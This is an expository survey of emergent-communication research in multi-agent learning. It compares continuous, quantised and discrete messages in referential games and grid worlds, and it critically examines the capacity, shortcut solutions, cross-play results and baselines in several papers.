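In a referential game, a sender sees a target object and sends a message about it, and a receiver uses the message to pick the target out of a set of candidates. The agents don't move or fight, so mistakes in steering or attacking can't lower their score. This makes the game a more direct test of messages than tasks with levers, pursuit or walking robots. It is the most common experiment in research on emergent communication. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2023), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, used it to compare continuous messages with two kinds of discrete ones.

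### One round of the game

At the start of a round, the program draws $n$ candidates at random from a collection of objects and marks one as the target. The others are distractors. The sender's encoder network turns the target into a vector, and a second network turns this vector into a message. The receiver's encoder turns each candidate $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and another network turns the message into a vector $z$ of the same length. The receiver scores every candidate by the dot product $z \cdot u_i$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

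$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot u_j)}.$$

The receiver picks the candidate with the highest probability. During training, the loss is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the target. If three candidates score 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, their probabilities are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The loss is 0.24 if the first candidate is the target and 1.74 if the second one is. Backpropagation uses this loss to adjust all four networks together. This is supervised learning, because the training procedure is given the right answer. Other researchers reward the agents for a correct choice and train the sender by reinforcement learning.

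A receiver that ignores the message and guesses among $n$ candidates is right $1/n$ of the time on average, which is 50% with two candidates and 0.01% with 10,000. A receiver with full information is right 100% of the time. Adding candidates therefore gives communication more room to improve accuracy, but it also requires more precise messages. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes the extreme case, the reconstruction game, in which the receiver gets no candidates and has to work out the target from the message alone.

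### Four games and three kinds of message

Carmeli and colleagues ran four games. In the object game, each of 10,000 objects has four attributes with ten possible values each, and the receiver chooses among up to all 10,000. In the image game, it chooses among up to 100 photographs, and the distractors never come from the target's class. In the sentence game, it picks a bank customer's question from up to 77. The last game uses the same questions, but the receiver picks the question's topic from up to 77 topics.

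A continuous word is a vector of 100 real numbers. To quantise a word, the program rescales these numbers to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds each to one of about ten levels, so that 0.27 becomes 0.3. A Gumbel-softmax word is one of 10, 50 or 100 symbols, depending on the game. The sender transmits one word or, with a recurrent network, a sequence of six. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new targets with the largest number of candidates, averaged over three runs.

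| Game (candidates) | Words | Continuous | Quantised | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (10,000) | One | 99.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| | Six | 100.0 | 100.0 | 15.2 |
| Images (100) | One | 96.2 | 96.2 | 13.2 |
| | Six | 67.5 | 67.3 | 3.3 |
| Sentences (77) | One | 94.5 | 94.5 | 3.5 |
| | Six | 98.9 | 98.9 | 6.8 |
| Topics (77) | One | 92.0 | 92.5 | 25.8 |
| | Six | 92.0 | 92.0 | 46.0 |

Quantised and continuous messages differ by at most half a percentage point, while Gumbel-softmax is far behind everywhere. Carmeli and colleagues tuned the Gumbel-softmax alphabet and message length extensively and the quantised messages very little, so a neglected baseline doesn't explain the gap. But the number of candidates matters a great deal. With only two objects to choose from, Gumbel-softmax reached 92.6% with one word and 99.7% with six.

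In these runs, the messages are rounded only after training, which does no visible harm. When Carmeli and colleagues also rounded during training, using the straight-through estimator, accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, object that rounding only after training creates a mismatch between training and use, which is a reasonable concern in general.

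### How much of the gap is capacity

Naming one of 10,000 objects takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. A single symbol from an alphabet of 100 carries 6.6 bits, so one-word Gumbel-softmax can't solve the full object game, however well it is trained. A quantised word of 100 digits carries about 332 bits. The comparison between quantised and continuous messages keeps the network, word length and gradient fixed, but the comparison with Gumbel-softmax changes both the capacity and the training method.

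It is possible to estimate how much the missing capacity costs. If several candidates share the target's message, the receiver can only guess among them. A code that spreads the objects evenly over $K$ messages therefore has an expected accuracy of about

$$\frac{K}{n}\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n\right).$$

With $K = 100$, this gives the second column below. The other columns show what Gumbel-softmax achieved in the object game, in percent.

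| Candidates | Best possible, 100 messages | One word | Six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5 | 92.6 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 62.8 | 97.4 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 17.9 | 83.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 44.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |

With 10,000 candidates, limited capacity explains almost all of the one-word messages' failure. With 100 candidates, it explains about 37 of the 82 missing percentage points, and the other 45 are due to a poor code or poor interpretation of it.

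Six-word messages did poorly despite having enough capacity. Six words from an alphabet of ten give a million possible messages, or 19.9 bits, but accuracy with 10,000 candidates was 15.2%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across the three runs. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages. In the image game, six words from an alphabet of 50 allow about 16 billion messages, but they did worse than one word.

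The number of different messages that the sender used on the test targets gives a better idea of what went wrong.

| Game | Test targets | Gumbel-softmax, one word | Gumbel-softmax, six words | Quantised, one word | Quantised, six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1,000 | 58 | 948 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images | 1,024 | 16 | 391 | 1,016 | 1,016 |
| Sentences | 1,001 | 8 | 116 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
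| Topics | 1,042 | 20 | 125 | 1,042 | 1,035 |

The topic game is the clearest case of a training failure. The sender could have given each of the 77 topics its own symbol, but it used only 20 of its 100 symbols. The receiver could therefore name at most 20 topics, which limits accuracy to about 26% if all topics are equally common. The measured accuracy was 25.8%. The image game looks similar. The sender used 16 of its 50 symbols, which limits accuracy to 16% with 100 candidates, and the agents reached 13.2%.

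Using many different messages isn't enough either. In the object game with six words, the sender produced 948 different messages for 1,000 targets. If it repeated itself at the same rate across all 10,000 objects, a receiver that knew the code perfectly could find roughly 60% of the targets. The actual receiver found 15%, so most of the loss probably comes from the receiver, which had never had these objects as targets during training.

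Quantised messages can be much shorter than 332 bits. In the object game, words of 50 symbols reached the top accuracy for every alphabet size when the program also rounded during training. Even a binary word of that length carries 50 bits, nearly four times the minimum. In the topic game, ten binary symbols reached 91% accuracy, about one percentage point below the best result.

*CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compares messages that are closer to equal capacity. The sender sees 20 objects that share a description, such as "red triangle", and the receiver has to find one matching object among 21 candidates. The test descriptions never occur in training. The quantised messages have only one to four bits more capacity than the Gumbel-softmax ones, whereas the difference was more than 300 bits in the one-word object game above.

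| Dataset | Gumbel-softmax | Quantised |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Pairs of digits | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Photographs | 44.2% | 57.1% |
| QR codes | 76.6% | 97.3% |

Quantised messages lead on three datasets and Gumbel-softmax on two. This fits the idea that capacity accounted for much of the earlier gap, but it isn't conclusive, because choosing among 21 candidates is also much easier than choosing among 10,000. In the earlier object game, Gumbel-softmax with six words had reached 97.4% with ten candidates, although it did much worse with ten photographs.

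### Copying the target into the message

Agents can get a perfect score with continuous messages without learning to describe anything. Carmeli and colleagues point out that the referential game has a trivial solution if both agents use the same encoder and the message is long enough to hold its output. The sender copies the target's vector into the message, and the receiver looks for the candidate with the same vector, so the agents don't need to agree on any vocabulary. If all vectors have length 1, the receiver can find the target by choosing the candidate whose dot product with the message is largest, because the target's dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with any different vector is smaller.

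The sentence game comes close to meeting both conditions. Both sides use the same pretrained language model, which stays fixed during training. The model's vectors have 768 numbers and a one-word message has 100, so the sender has to compress the vector, and accuracy is slightly below perfect.

Rounding barely affects this shortcut, because a vector of 100 numbers is still much closer to its own rounded copy than to another object's vector. This may be why quantised messages perform about as well as continuous ones. If so, the similar performance mainly shows that rounding does little harm in this game, and it is weak evidence about whether agents can learn a language.

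The topic game removes the shortcut of copying, because the sender has a customer's question and the receiver has a list of topic names. Many questions share a topic, so 77 different messages are enough. Carmeli and colleagues therefore expect continuous messages to have no advantage except easier training. Quantised messages also tied with continuous ones, at about 92%, roughly matching the best dedicated classifiers for this dataset at the time.

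Even so, the sender with one quantised word produced 1,042 different messages for 1,042 questions. It was passing on details of each question and leaving the receiver to do much of the sorting into topics. With ten binary symbols, the sender used about 200 different messages and lost only a point of accuracy. This is much closer to a vocabulary of topics, though still more than twice as large as necessary.

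### Success on pictures of nothing

Agents can also find shortcuts when their messages are discrete. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt an earlier game in which a sender sees two photographs of different things, knows which one is the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the same two photographs in random order. In a harder version, the receiver gets different photographs of the same two things, so the sender might see one beaver and the receiver another. The researchers hoped this would push the agents to name the thing rather than the picture.

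They then tested trained agents on random numbers in place of photographs. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no objects, so the agents can't have been naming beavers. A rule such as "send symbol 1 if the target has the larger value at position 7, and symbol 2 otherwise" needs only one bit and works on any pair of inputs. Bouchacourt and Baroni found evidence for comparisons of this kind. When they kept the same pair of noise vectors but swapped which one was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases.

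The agents' internal vectors had also drifted away from what the pictures show. Two similar photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's vectors, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Meanwhile, the sender and the receiver had become almost perfectly aligned, with a correlation of 0.98 between their similarity patterns. The agents therefore agreed with each other, but a person who tried to compile a dictionary from their symbols would find no stable meanings.

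Results from 2026 show the same with longer messages. One dataset in *CtD* consists of QR codes that each encode five words, such as "circle", "red", "massive", "classic" and "ceramic". The agents picked the right code about 95% of the time, but their messages scored 0.17 on a measure that equals 1 when each symbol stands for exactly one concept. For two descriptions that differed only in the last word, "ceramic" or "leather", the sender's messages had no symbols in common. Agents can therefore be accurate while using a code that nobody can read, even if every message is a short string of symbols.

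### A thousand candidates

Games with two candidates make such shortcuts easy and hide differences between codes. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained agents on ImageNet photographs with 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates. The sender transmitted ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, or about 43 bits, and learned by reinforcement learning. When tested with 16 candidates, all the agents scored above 99.7%, and the differences were within the noise. When tested with 1,024 candidates, agents trained with 64, 256 and 1,024 scored 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1%.

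The usual small test would have ranked these codes as equal, and training on the harder game produced better ones. The experiment has no continuous arm, so it can't show whether symbols or vectors cope better with many candidates. It does show that a comparison with 16 candidates could easily miss any difference between them.

Larger games were also harder to train. Going from 20 to 1,024 candidates lowered the average training accuracy from 98.9% to 76.0%, with large differences between the ten runs. Chaabouni and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty that keeps the sender's policy close to a slowly moving average of its past versions. With the penalty, average accuracy was 99.8% with 20 candidates and 98.3% with 1,024.

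Agent pairs with nearly equal scores can also have codes that work very differently on other data. The researchers took ten pairs of agents trained on ImageNet and tested them on photographs of faces without further training. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 points scored 27.9% and 68.5% on faces.

### Harder games since 2025

Recent work mostly compares ways of learning discrete messages. *VQEL* gives the sender a codebook, a list of learned vectors. At each step, the sender finds the vector closest to its internal state and sends that vector's position in the list. The sender first plays the game with itself, so gradients can flow through the whole loop and it doesn't have to start by learning from reward alone. It then plays with a separate receiver, and REINFORCE adjusts the code it already has. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah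 report that agents with this preparation did better than agents that learned only by playing together. This matters because the sender gets only a score from its partner, while most methods in Carmeli and colleagues' comparison need gradients to pass from one agent to the other.

*CtD* also uses a codebook and adds a preparatory stage in which all the sender's targets share exactly one concept, such as "blue". When the data consisted of separable concepts, accuracy on new combinations rose sharply, from 27% to 100% for synthetic objects, from 21% to 99% for coloured shapes and from 42% to 81% for pairs of digits. For photographs it rose only from 63% to 65%, and for QR codes it fell slightly. The method is partly designed, since the researchers choose the concepts for the preparatory games and set the message length to the number of concepts in a description, but the symbols still get their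 meaning in training.

The format of a discrete message can matter even when its capacity doesn't change. In one of Kaszyński's experiments, the receiver compared two balls on a ramp and decided which one was bouncier and which had more friction. The senders transmitted either two symbols from an alphabet of five or one symbol from an alphabet of 25, so both formats allowed 25 messages, or 4.6 bits. On unseen combinations of bounciness and friction, accuracy was 71.2% with one symbol. With two symbols, it was 79.3% in the 43 runs where each position came to stand mostly for one property, and 75.9% in the other 37. The advantage depends on the task. When the agents communicated about categories of images, they memorised a code for each class.

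Tasks can also become harder after training. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) give the example of a sender that learned to send "dog" because the distractors were always cars and airplanes. The message becomes useless when the distractors are other breeds of dog. In their experiments, agents trained with REINFORCE lost accuracy when test images contained two objects or digits instead of one, and when the distractors in ImageNet games came from the target's own class.

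Their remedy lets the sender revise its message before sending it. The sender learned to read messages in the earlier games against itself, and it uses that reading module as a stand-in for the receiver. If the module can't tell the target from the distractors, the sender adjusts its message generator and tries again, sometimes with a longer message. Accuracy improved consistently, without any extra exchange between the agents. The method requires the sender to know the distractors, and the sender's reading of a message may differ from the receiver's. A sender that copies the target's whole vector might need no revision, because the vector can contain the breed whether or not the distractors make it relevant. None of these recent experiments compares the two approaches.

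## Partners and situations not met in training

Researchers usually test a sender with the receiver it trained with, but in use an agent may meet other partners and have to describe things it never saw in training. A common argument is that discrete messages should work better in both cases. Most of the evidence concerns new situations, and the case for new partners is much weaker.

### The word "cat"

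In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) explain the argument with the word "cat". Two people who have met different cats have different ideas of what a cat is, but they can talk about cats because they share the word.

Rounding numbers has a similar effect. Suppose one robot sends 0.27 for a red landmark and another, trained almost identically, sends 0.31. A listener trained only with the first robot has never seen 0.31. If both robots round to one decimal place, both send 0.3. This works only if the two numbers round to the same value. For example, 0.34 and 0.36 become 0.3 and 0.4, which are further apart than before.

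A finite code should also be easier for a newcomer to learn. If ten symbols are equally common, a newcomer needs about 19 examples on average to see nine of them in use, and can then work out the tenth by elimination. A continuous code has no list of entries, so the newcomer has to learn a function, which isn't always harder. If the newcomer's vectors of 16 numbers differ from the group's only by a linear transformation, 16 linearly independent examples are enough to determine it.

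Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They cut a vector into $G$ segments and replace each segment with the nearest of $L$ vectors in a learned codebook, so that a message consists of $G$ symbols. They then bound how far a quantity computed from the messages, such as the loss, can differ between $n$ examples and the distribution that the examples came from. With discrete messages, the bound is proportional to

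$$\sqrt{\frac{G \ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $1-\delta$ is the probability that it holds. With vectors of $m$ numbers, $m \ln(4\sqrt{nm})$ replaces $G \ln L$, and there is an additional term for noise. In their example, 15 symbols from a codebook of 30 give $G \ln L \approx 51$, while a vector of 100,000 numbers gives about 1.2 million for $n$ = 10,000. Messages between agents are rarely that long, however. For a vector of 16 numbers the figure is about 118, which is not a dramatic difference. The theorem also assumes that the examples and the test cases come from the same distribution, so it doesn't directly cover unfamiliar partners or situations.

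Liu and colleagues tested discretised messages in unfamiliar situations, though these messages passed between parts of a single network. Discretisation improved the predictions of a network that learned how five objects move and was then tested on three or two. In eight Atari games with starting points that differed from training, the discretised network had a higher average score in every game. In Pong it scored 0.30, against 0.14 without discretisation. Liu and colleagues count six of these improvements as statistically significant, but their table has only five p-values below 0.05, and the p-value for Boxing is 0.69. Discretising the messages also worked better than discretising other parts of the network.

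This is reasonable evidence that discrete messages can help with new situations. But the parts of each network trained together and used one shared codebook, which agents that had not trained together would lack.

### One symbol, two meanings

As in the speaker-listener task, groups that train separately can settle on different codes that work equally well. If each group's code is picked at random, a listener from one group does no better than guessing when it interprets messages from the other group's sender. Rounding the messages can't help, because they contain no small errors to remove.

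The usual test of how well agents work with unfamiliar partners is cross-play. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes cross-play as developers agreeing on a learning rule, training their teams independently, and then combining members of different teams. Agents that have trained only with their own team often fail.

Even two agents that trained together may not share a language. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) tested this by having each agent play with itself. In pairs that did well together, each agent had developed its own idiolect, which its partner had learned to understand but didn't use. In groups of more than two, agents did as well with themselves as with others, so they had developed a common language.

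Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, show that agents can succeed together without using signals the same way, which can cause trouble later. In their game, one agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal, and another agent receives it and opens or closes a switch. The sender never sees what the other agent does, and neither knows which action is right for which light. Suppose opening is right for red. Agent A sends "x" for red, and B responds by opening the switch. When B is the sender, it sends "y" for red, and A responds by opening the switch. Every round succeeds, but A would take the wrong action if it received "x".

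Kondylidis and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 1,000 runs, and every pair learned to coordinate perfectly. In about 40% of the runs, the two agents used the signals in the same way, and in another 40% they used them in exactly opposite ways. After a third agent was added, the groups earned only 80% of the maximum reward on average, even after another 10,000 episodes. If one of the original agents uses "x" for red and the other uses it for green, the newcomer can't learn a single meaning for it.

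Groups of three agents that had all interacted with each other reached 99% of the maximum, and still did so after a fourth agent joined. But when two of the three couldn't interact during the first phase, the group reached only 71% after the researchers lifted the restriction, so the number of agents wasn't enough by itself. The experiment shows that a finite vocabulary and a perfect score don't guarantee a shared code. It used only discrete signals, so it doesn't show whether continuous ones would do better.

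### Agents that trained on different images

*Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares discrete and continuous messages between agents that trained separately. Each agent is an autoencoder, with a speaker network that compresses an image and a listener network that reconstructs it. Each agent mostly saw images of one class, such as a single digit, and the overlap with other agents' training images varied from 5% to 90%. The researchers then paired one agent's speaker with another agent's listener and measured the error in the reconstructed images.

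The continuous baseline was a plain autoencoder, which sends its vector unchanged. For discrete messages, the speaker replaced the vector with one token from a learned codebook, or cut it into segments and replaced each with a token. A single token did about as well as the continuous vector. With 32 tokens, the average error was 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% lower than the baseline's on three standard image collections, and 7.1% lower on medical images of the eye. In a separate experiment where agents trained with one another, they learned fastest with continuous messages, so the advantage of tokens appeared only between agents that had not trained together.

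The result is weaker evidence about shared vocabularies than it seems. In the published algorithm, the message passes through the speaker's own codebook before it reaches the listener, so the listener receives the speaker's vectors and doesn't need to look up symbols in its own codebook. If the speaker sent only the number of an entry, say 17, the listener would look up entry 17 in a different codebook, and the problem of arbitrary meanings would return.

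The 32-token messages are also closer to rounding than to a vocabulary. For handwritten digits, each token encodes only two of the vector's 64 numbers, using a codebook of 512 entries. A message can therefore carry up to 32 × 9 = 288 bits, compared with 9 for a single token. The percentages also don't measure how well the strangers understood each other, because they aren't compared with a no-message baseline, such as the error of a listener that always draws the average image.

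The result reversed against a stronger continuous baseline, a variational autoencoder. This model also sends vectors, but it adds random noise to them during training and penalises the speaker if their distribution differs too much from a standard bell curve. When the agents' training images overlapped little, the variational autoencoder had a lower error than the 32-token code, which in turn beat the plain autoencoder. Chen and colleagues reported this in an early version of the paper and still do in the latest revision, from October 2024, which lists it as a limitation in the abstract.

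The researchers found one exception. In a hybrid model that sent half of each message as tokens and half as noisy vectors, the tokens did better when the training images overlapped by more than 90%. This advantage disappeared with purely discrete and purely continuous agents. Chen and colleagues suspect that tokens are harder to optimise. Another possible explanation is that the noise makes listeners tolerant of small differences and the penalty keeps all the agents' messages within a similar range. The claim in the paper's title holds only against the weaker continuous baseline.

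### Symbols that have neighbours

One-hot symbols are all equally different, so a listener that receives an unfamiliar symbol can't guess its meaning from similar ones. To address this, *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives each symbol a position in a continuous space. The speaker still chooses one symbol from a finite list, using Gumbel-softmax, but the listener receives the symbol's coordinates with added noise.

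The positions of symbols can affect the reward. For example, suppose there are three symbols, and confusing the first two is harmless. One-hot symbols sit at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each about 1.41 from the others. Moving the first two to (1, 1, 0) increases their distance from the third to about 1.73, so the listener makes fewer harmful mistakes. In a simulation with a noise level of 0.5, this raised the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96.

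Giving symbols learned positions doesn't remove the limits of a finite vocabulary. In a task where agents had to communicate arbitrary locations, continuous messages earned −97.8, compared with −113.6 for five symbols with learned positions and −111.8 for five one-hot symbols.

Tucker and colleagues tested new situations by training agents on eight of the ten image classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They withheld one animal and one vehicle, and trained 120 teams to cover every such pair five times. The listener had to pick the right image out of two. They also gave each team 100 labelled examples of the messages it should send. For continuous messages and positioned symbols, each message was three numbers derived from a language model's representation of the class name. They fixed the symbols' positions in the same way, so the vocabulary in this test was largely designed.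 The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

| Message | Classes | Continuous | Positioned symbols | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | Familiar | 91 | 93 | 96 |
| Class name | New | 55 | 58 | 50 |
| Speaker's own message | New | 68 | 66 | 69 |
| People's descriptions | Familiar | 73 | 70 | n/a |
| People's descriptions | New | 53 | 56 | n/a |

With new classes, positioned symbols did slightly better than continuous messages when the messages came from class names or people's descriptions. With familiar classes, continuous messages did better on people's descriptions with 100 labelled examples, but positioned symbols did better with 1,000. One-hot symbols did no better than guessing on new class names, because the listener never learned what those symbols mean.

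These differences are small, and every score for new classes is low given how easy the test is. The two new classes were always an animal and a vehicle, so a listener could score 100% just by telling animals from vehicles. The larger gain seems to come from the space that the designers supplied, which continuous messages can use too. When training included neither noise nor a smaller penalty for confusing one animal with another, the score of positioned symbols on new class names fell from 58% to 53%.

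Tucker and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the symbols. This time, the agents learned the symbols' positions themselves, in two dimensions. Participants saw a map of eight symbols with labels such as "dog" and "truck" and one unlabeled symbol, and chose which of two images the unlabeled symbol referred to. They were right 70% of the time with this map and 66% of the time with a map based on the language model. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073).

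The five trained models varied a lot around this average. Four scored between 70% and 79%, while the fifth, which had failed to train properly, scored 49%. The advantage is statistically significant without the failed model, but excluding it after seeing the results is a bit generous to learned codes, since training failures are a real drawback of them. The experiment does show that people can sometimes interpret a learned symbol they haven't seen before, but it doesn't compare symbols with continuous messages.

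### Newcomers and strangers since 2023

Agents built on different pretrained networks can also share a continuous code. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, froze seven image-recognition networks that differed in design or training and added small layers for sending and reading messages. A receiver had to find the right image among 64. When sender and receiver used different networks but trained together, they reached 95.3% accuracy with messages of 16 numbers and 99.2% with messages of 64 numbers. A single group containing all seven networks reached 96.8% and 98.2%, respectively.

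Mahaut and colleagues found that a new network learned the group's code faster than the enlarged group could develop one from scratch. They also tried discrete messages, which had no clear advantage and were harder to train. This counts against the idea that newcomers need a finite code, although a newcomer that trains with the group is no longer an unfamiliar partner.

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained 16 separate groups of each size, then tested pairs of agents from different groups, which had never had any contact. The sender drew a picture with straight strokes, each defined by the coordinates of its two ends, and the receiver chose among ten images. The correct one was a different image of the same kind of thing the sender had seen.

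| Images | Group size | Accuracy with strangers | Accuracy within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 22.9% | 95% |
| | 256 | 89.8% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15.7% | 60% |
| | 64 | 46.0% | 60% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the largest groups closed 94% of the gap between guessing and within-group accuracy for digits, and 72% for CIFAR-10. Within-group scores are the same for all group sizes because Kim stopped training each group when it reached that score. Larger groups' drawings looked more like the images, though they were still very abstract, and agents whose drawings were closer to the images did better with strangers. Having many agents on only one side, such as many senders with one receiver, helped much less.

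Kim argues that symbols are at a disadvantage with unfamiliar partners, because swapping their meanings gives an equally good code, while a drawing can resemble what it refers to. The experiment did not test symbols, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown. It does show that strangers can understand continuous messages when a message's form is tied to its meaning.

Another way to help agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners is to give them all the same conventions beforehand. Researchers have tested this with mixed teams that learned a designed vocabulary in a grid world. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* with language-model agents that received human players' conventions for the card game Hanabi in plain English.

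## Grid worlds: designed messages against learned ones

Conventions fixed in advance may also help agents that do train together. Two grid-world studies from 2025 compare designed messages with learned ones, and both report that the designed approach did clearly better. Hill and colleagues, in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, designed the network that produces the messages and let training determine what the symbols mean. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a small vocabulary with fixed meanings and taught it to their agents.

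### Two agents and two goals

In Hill and colleagues' task, two agents move around a square grid that contains two goals, and they succeed when they occupy both. At each step an agent can stay still or move left, right, up or down. The agents have to find the goals and avoid heading for the same one.

Hill and colleagues tested two kinds of message. One is a single bit with no prescribed meaning. Each agent's network chooses an action and a bit, and the teammate receives the bit one step later. The training rule treats the bit as a second action, much as REINFORCE does. They hoped that 0 would come to mean "I am heading for the first goal" and 1 "I am heading for the second".

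The other kind of message summarises what the sender expects to do next. The sender encodes its observation and the last message it received as a vector $z_0$. Its own policy then picks a hypothetical action $\tilde a_0$, and another network calculates the vector that should follow. The general step is

$$z_{k+1} = \text{ReLU}\left(W\,[z_k, e(\tilde a_k)] + b\right),$$

where $e(\tilde a_k)$ is a vector that stands for the action, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Three such steps give a short imagined trajectory. An attention layer combines its vectors into one, and eight output layers each use the result to choose one of eight symbols. The sender takes its real action from $z_0$, so the imagined trajectory doesn't directly steer the agent that imagines it. It can only help through the message or by changing what the network learns.

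The agents could see two cells in each direction and had 200 steps. The table gives their success rates.

| Grid | No messages | One free bit | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Hill and colleagues conclude that engineered structure works better than purely emergent protocols for complex coordination. Its lead is very large, but only some of the possible reasons have to do with design.

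### One bit against twenty-four

The plan message is much larger than the one-bit free message. Its eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight, carry 8 × log₂ 8 = 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million messages, while the free message allows two. Naming a cell on the 15×15 grid takes log₂ 225 ≈ 7.8 bits, so a plan message can hold the positions of both goals, but a free message can't identify even one. In principle, an agent could send a position one bit at a time over eight steps. But these networks take as input only the last four observations and the latest message, so the receiver can't accumulate the bits.

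Hill and colleagues also tested free messages of different sizes, with alphabets of 2 to 100 symbols and one to four symbols per step, as well as ten binary symbols. Only messages of a single symbol from an alphabet of two or three exceeded 1% success. The largest format that failed, four symbols from an alphabet of 100, can carry 26.6 bits, slightly more than the plan message, so extra capacity alone doesn't make the free messages succeed.

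The researchers' explanation is that a larger set of messages adds noise to the learning signal and makes it harder to work out which message earned the reward. This is plausible but incomplete, because the plan messages also come from a huge set and are learned from reward in the same way. The difference must come from something in the network that produces them. It could be the imagined trajectory, as Hill and colleagues argue, or the additional layers between the observation and the symbols. The study doesn't include an agent with the same attention and output layers but no imagined steps, which would have separated these possibilities.

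The word "engineered" also overstates how much of the method was designed by hand. Nobody assigned meanings to the eight symbols, and the agents learned them from reward. The training objective, as described, doesn't reward accurate predictions either, so the imagined trajectory need not resemble the agent's actual path. The protocol is structured, but the experiment compares two ways of learning discrete messages and has no hand-written arm. The plan messages therefore lack the usual advantages of a hand-written code, and a person would find the eight learned symbols no easier to interpret than a learned bit. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of four agents searching a 50×50 grid, identifies those advantages as interpretability and reproducibility, which matter when people have to diagnose a failure.

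It is also unclear how much the messages contributed to the agents' success. For the free bit, Hill and colleagues checked this on a 6×6 grid by replacing every message with 0 after training. Success fell from 89.4% to 88.6% when the agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they could see only three cells in each direction. Both drops are small, though Hill and colleagues stress that the drop is larger under partial observability. Distinguishing the larger drop from noise would take more than 6,000 test episodes per condition, and the smaller one about 12,000. Hill and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates.

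They also report that agents behaved differently depending on the bit they received. For example, one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. But when both agents see the whole grid, the sender's bit and the receiver's move can both depend on where the goals are, so they can be correlated even if the receiver ignores the bit. The silencing test is better evidence, and it suggests that the bit hardly mattered on the small grid.

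The study has no such test for the plan messages, and this is its most important gap. If agents with plan messages still succeeded after the researchers silenced the agents, the extra network would have helped them learn to act, and the content of the messages would not matter.

The results table gives one success rate per method and no spread across training runs. A lead of 69 points is unlikely to be luck. But the free-bit agents were fragile, and changing the size of their network usually slowed training or made it fail. Their 30.8% and 12.2% could therefore be quite different in another run.

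### Solving the task in silence

Hill and colleagues interpret the 0% success of agents without messages as a sign that the task requires communication. However, it is possible to write a rule that solves the task without any messages. Suppose that the goals don't move, walls stop an agent that walks into them, the agents don't block each other, and an agent that sees two cells in each direction sees a 5×5 square. On the 10×10 grid, each agent does the following:

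1. It walks nine steps up and nine steps left. Wherever it started, it is now in the top-left corner.
2. It walks four steps to the third row and third column, then five steps right, five down and five left. After 37 steps in total, it has seen every cell.
3. Agent 1 goes to the goal that comes first in reading order, and agent 2 goes to the other one. This takes at most 14 steps.

The agents finish in at most 51 steps. With a longer sweep, the same rule takes at most 96 steps on the 15×15 grid, under the limit of 200. The rule only works if the two agents can follow different instructions, and Hill and colleagues' agents could. *Scaling Multi-Agent Coordination Through Explicit Intention Communication*, a companion paper on the same experiment, specifies that each agent has its own network weights. One agent could therefore have learned to prefer one goal and its teammate the other.

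A much simpler rule would also beat the learned bit. If each agent wandered until it saw a goal and then stood on it, the two agents would end up on different goals about half the time.

The 0% therefore reflects a failure of training. The networks' short memory may be part of the cause, since an agent that has seen four blank views in a row can't tell whether it has already searched that part of the grid. Messages might make up for this. Each message depends on the last one received, so two agents can pass information back and forth and use the channel as a shared memory, which would hold very little with one-bit messages and much more with 24-bit messages. This is a guess, but a no-message baseline with a recurrent network would test it.

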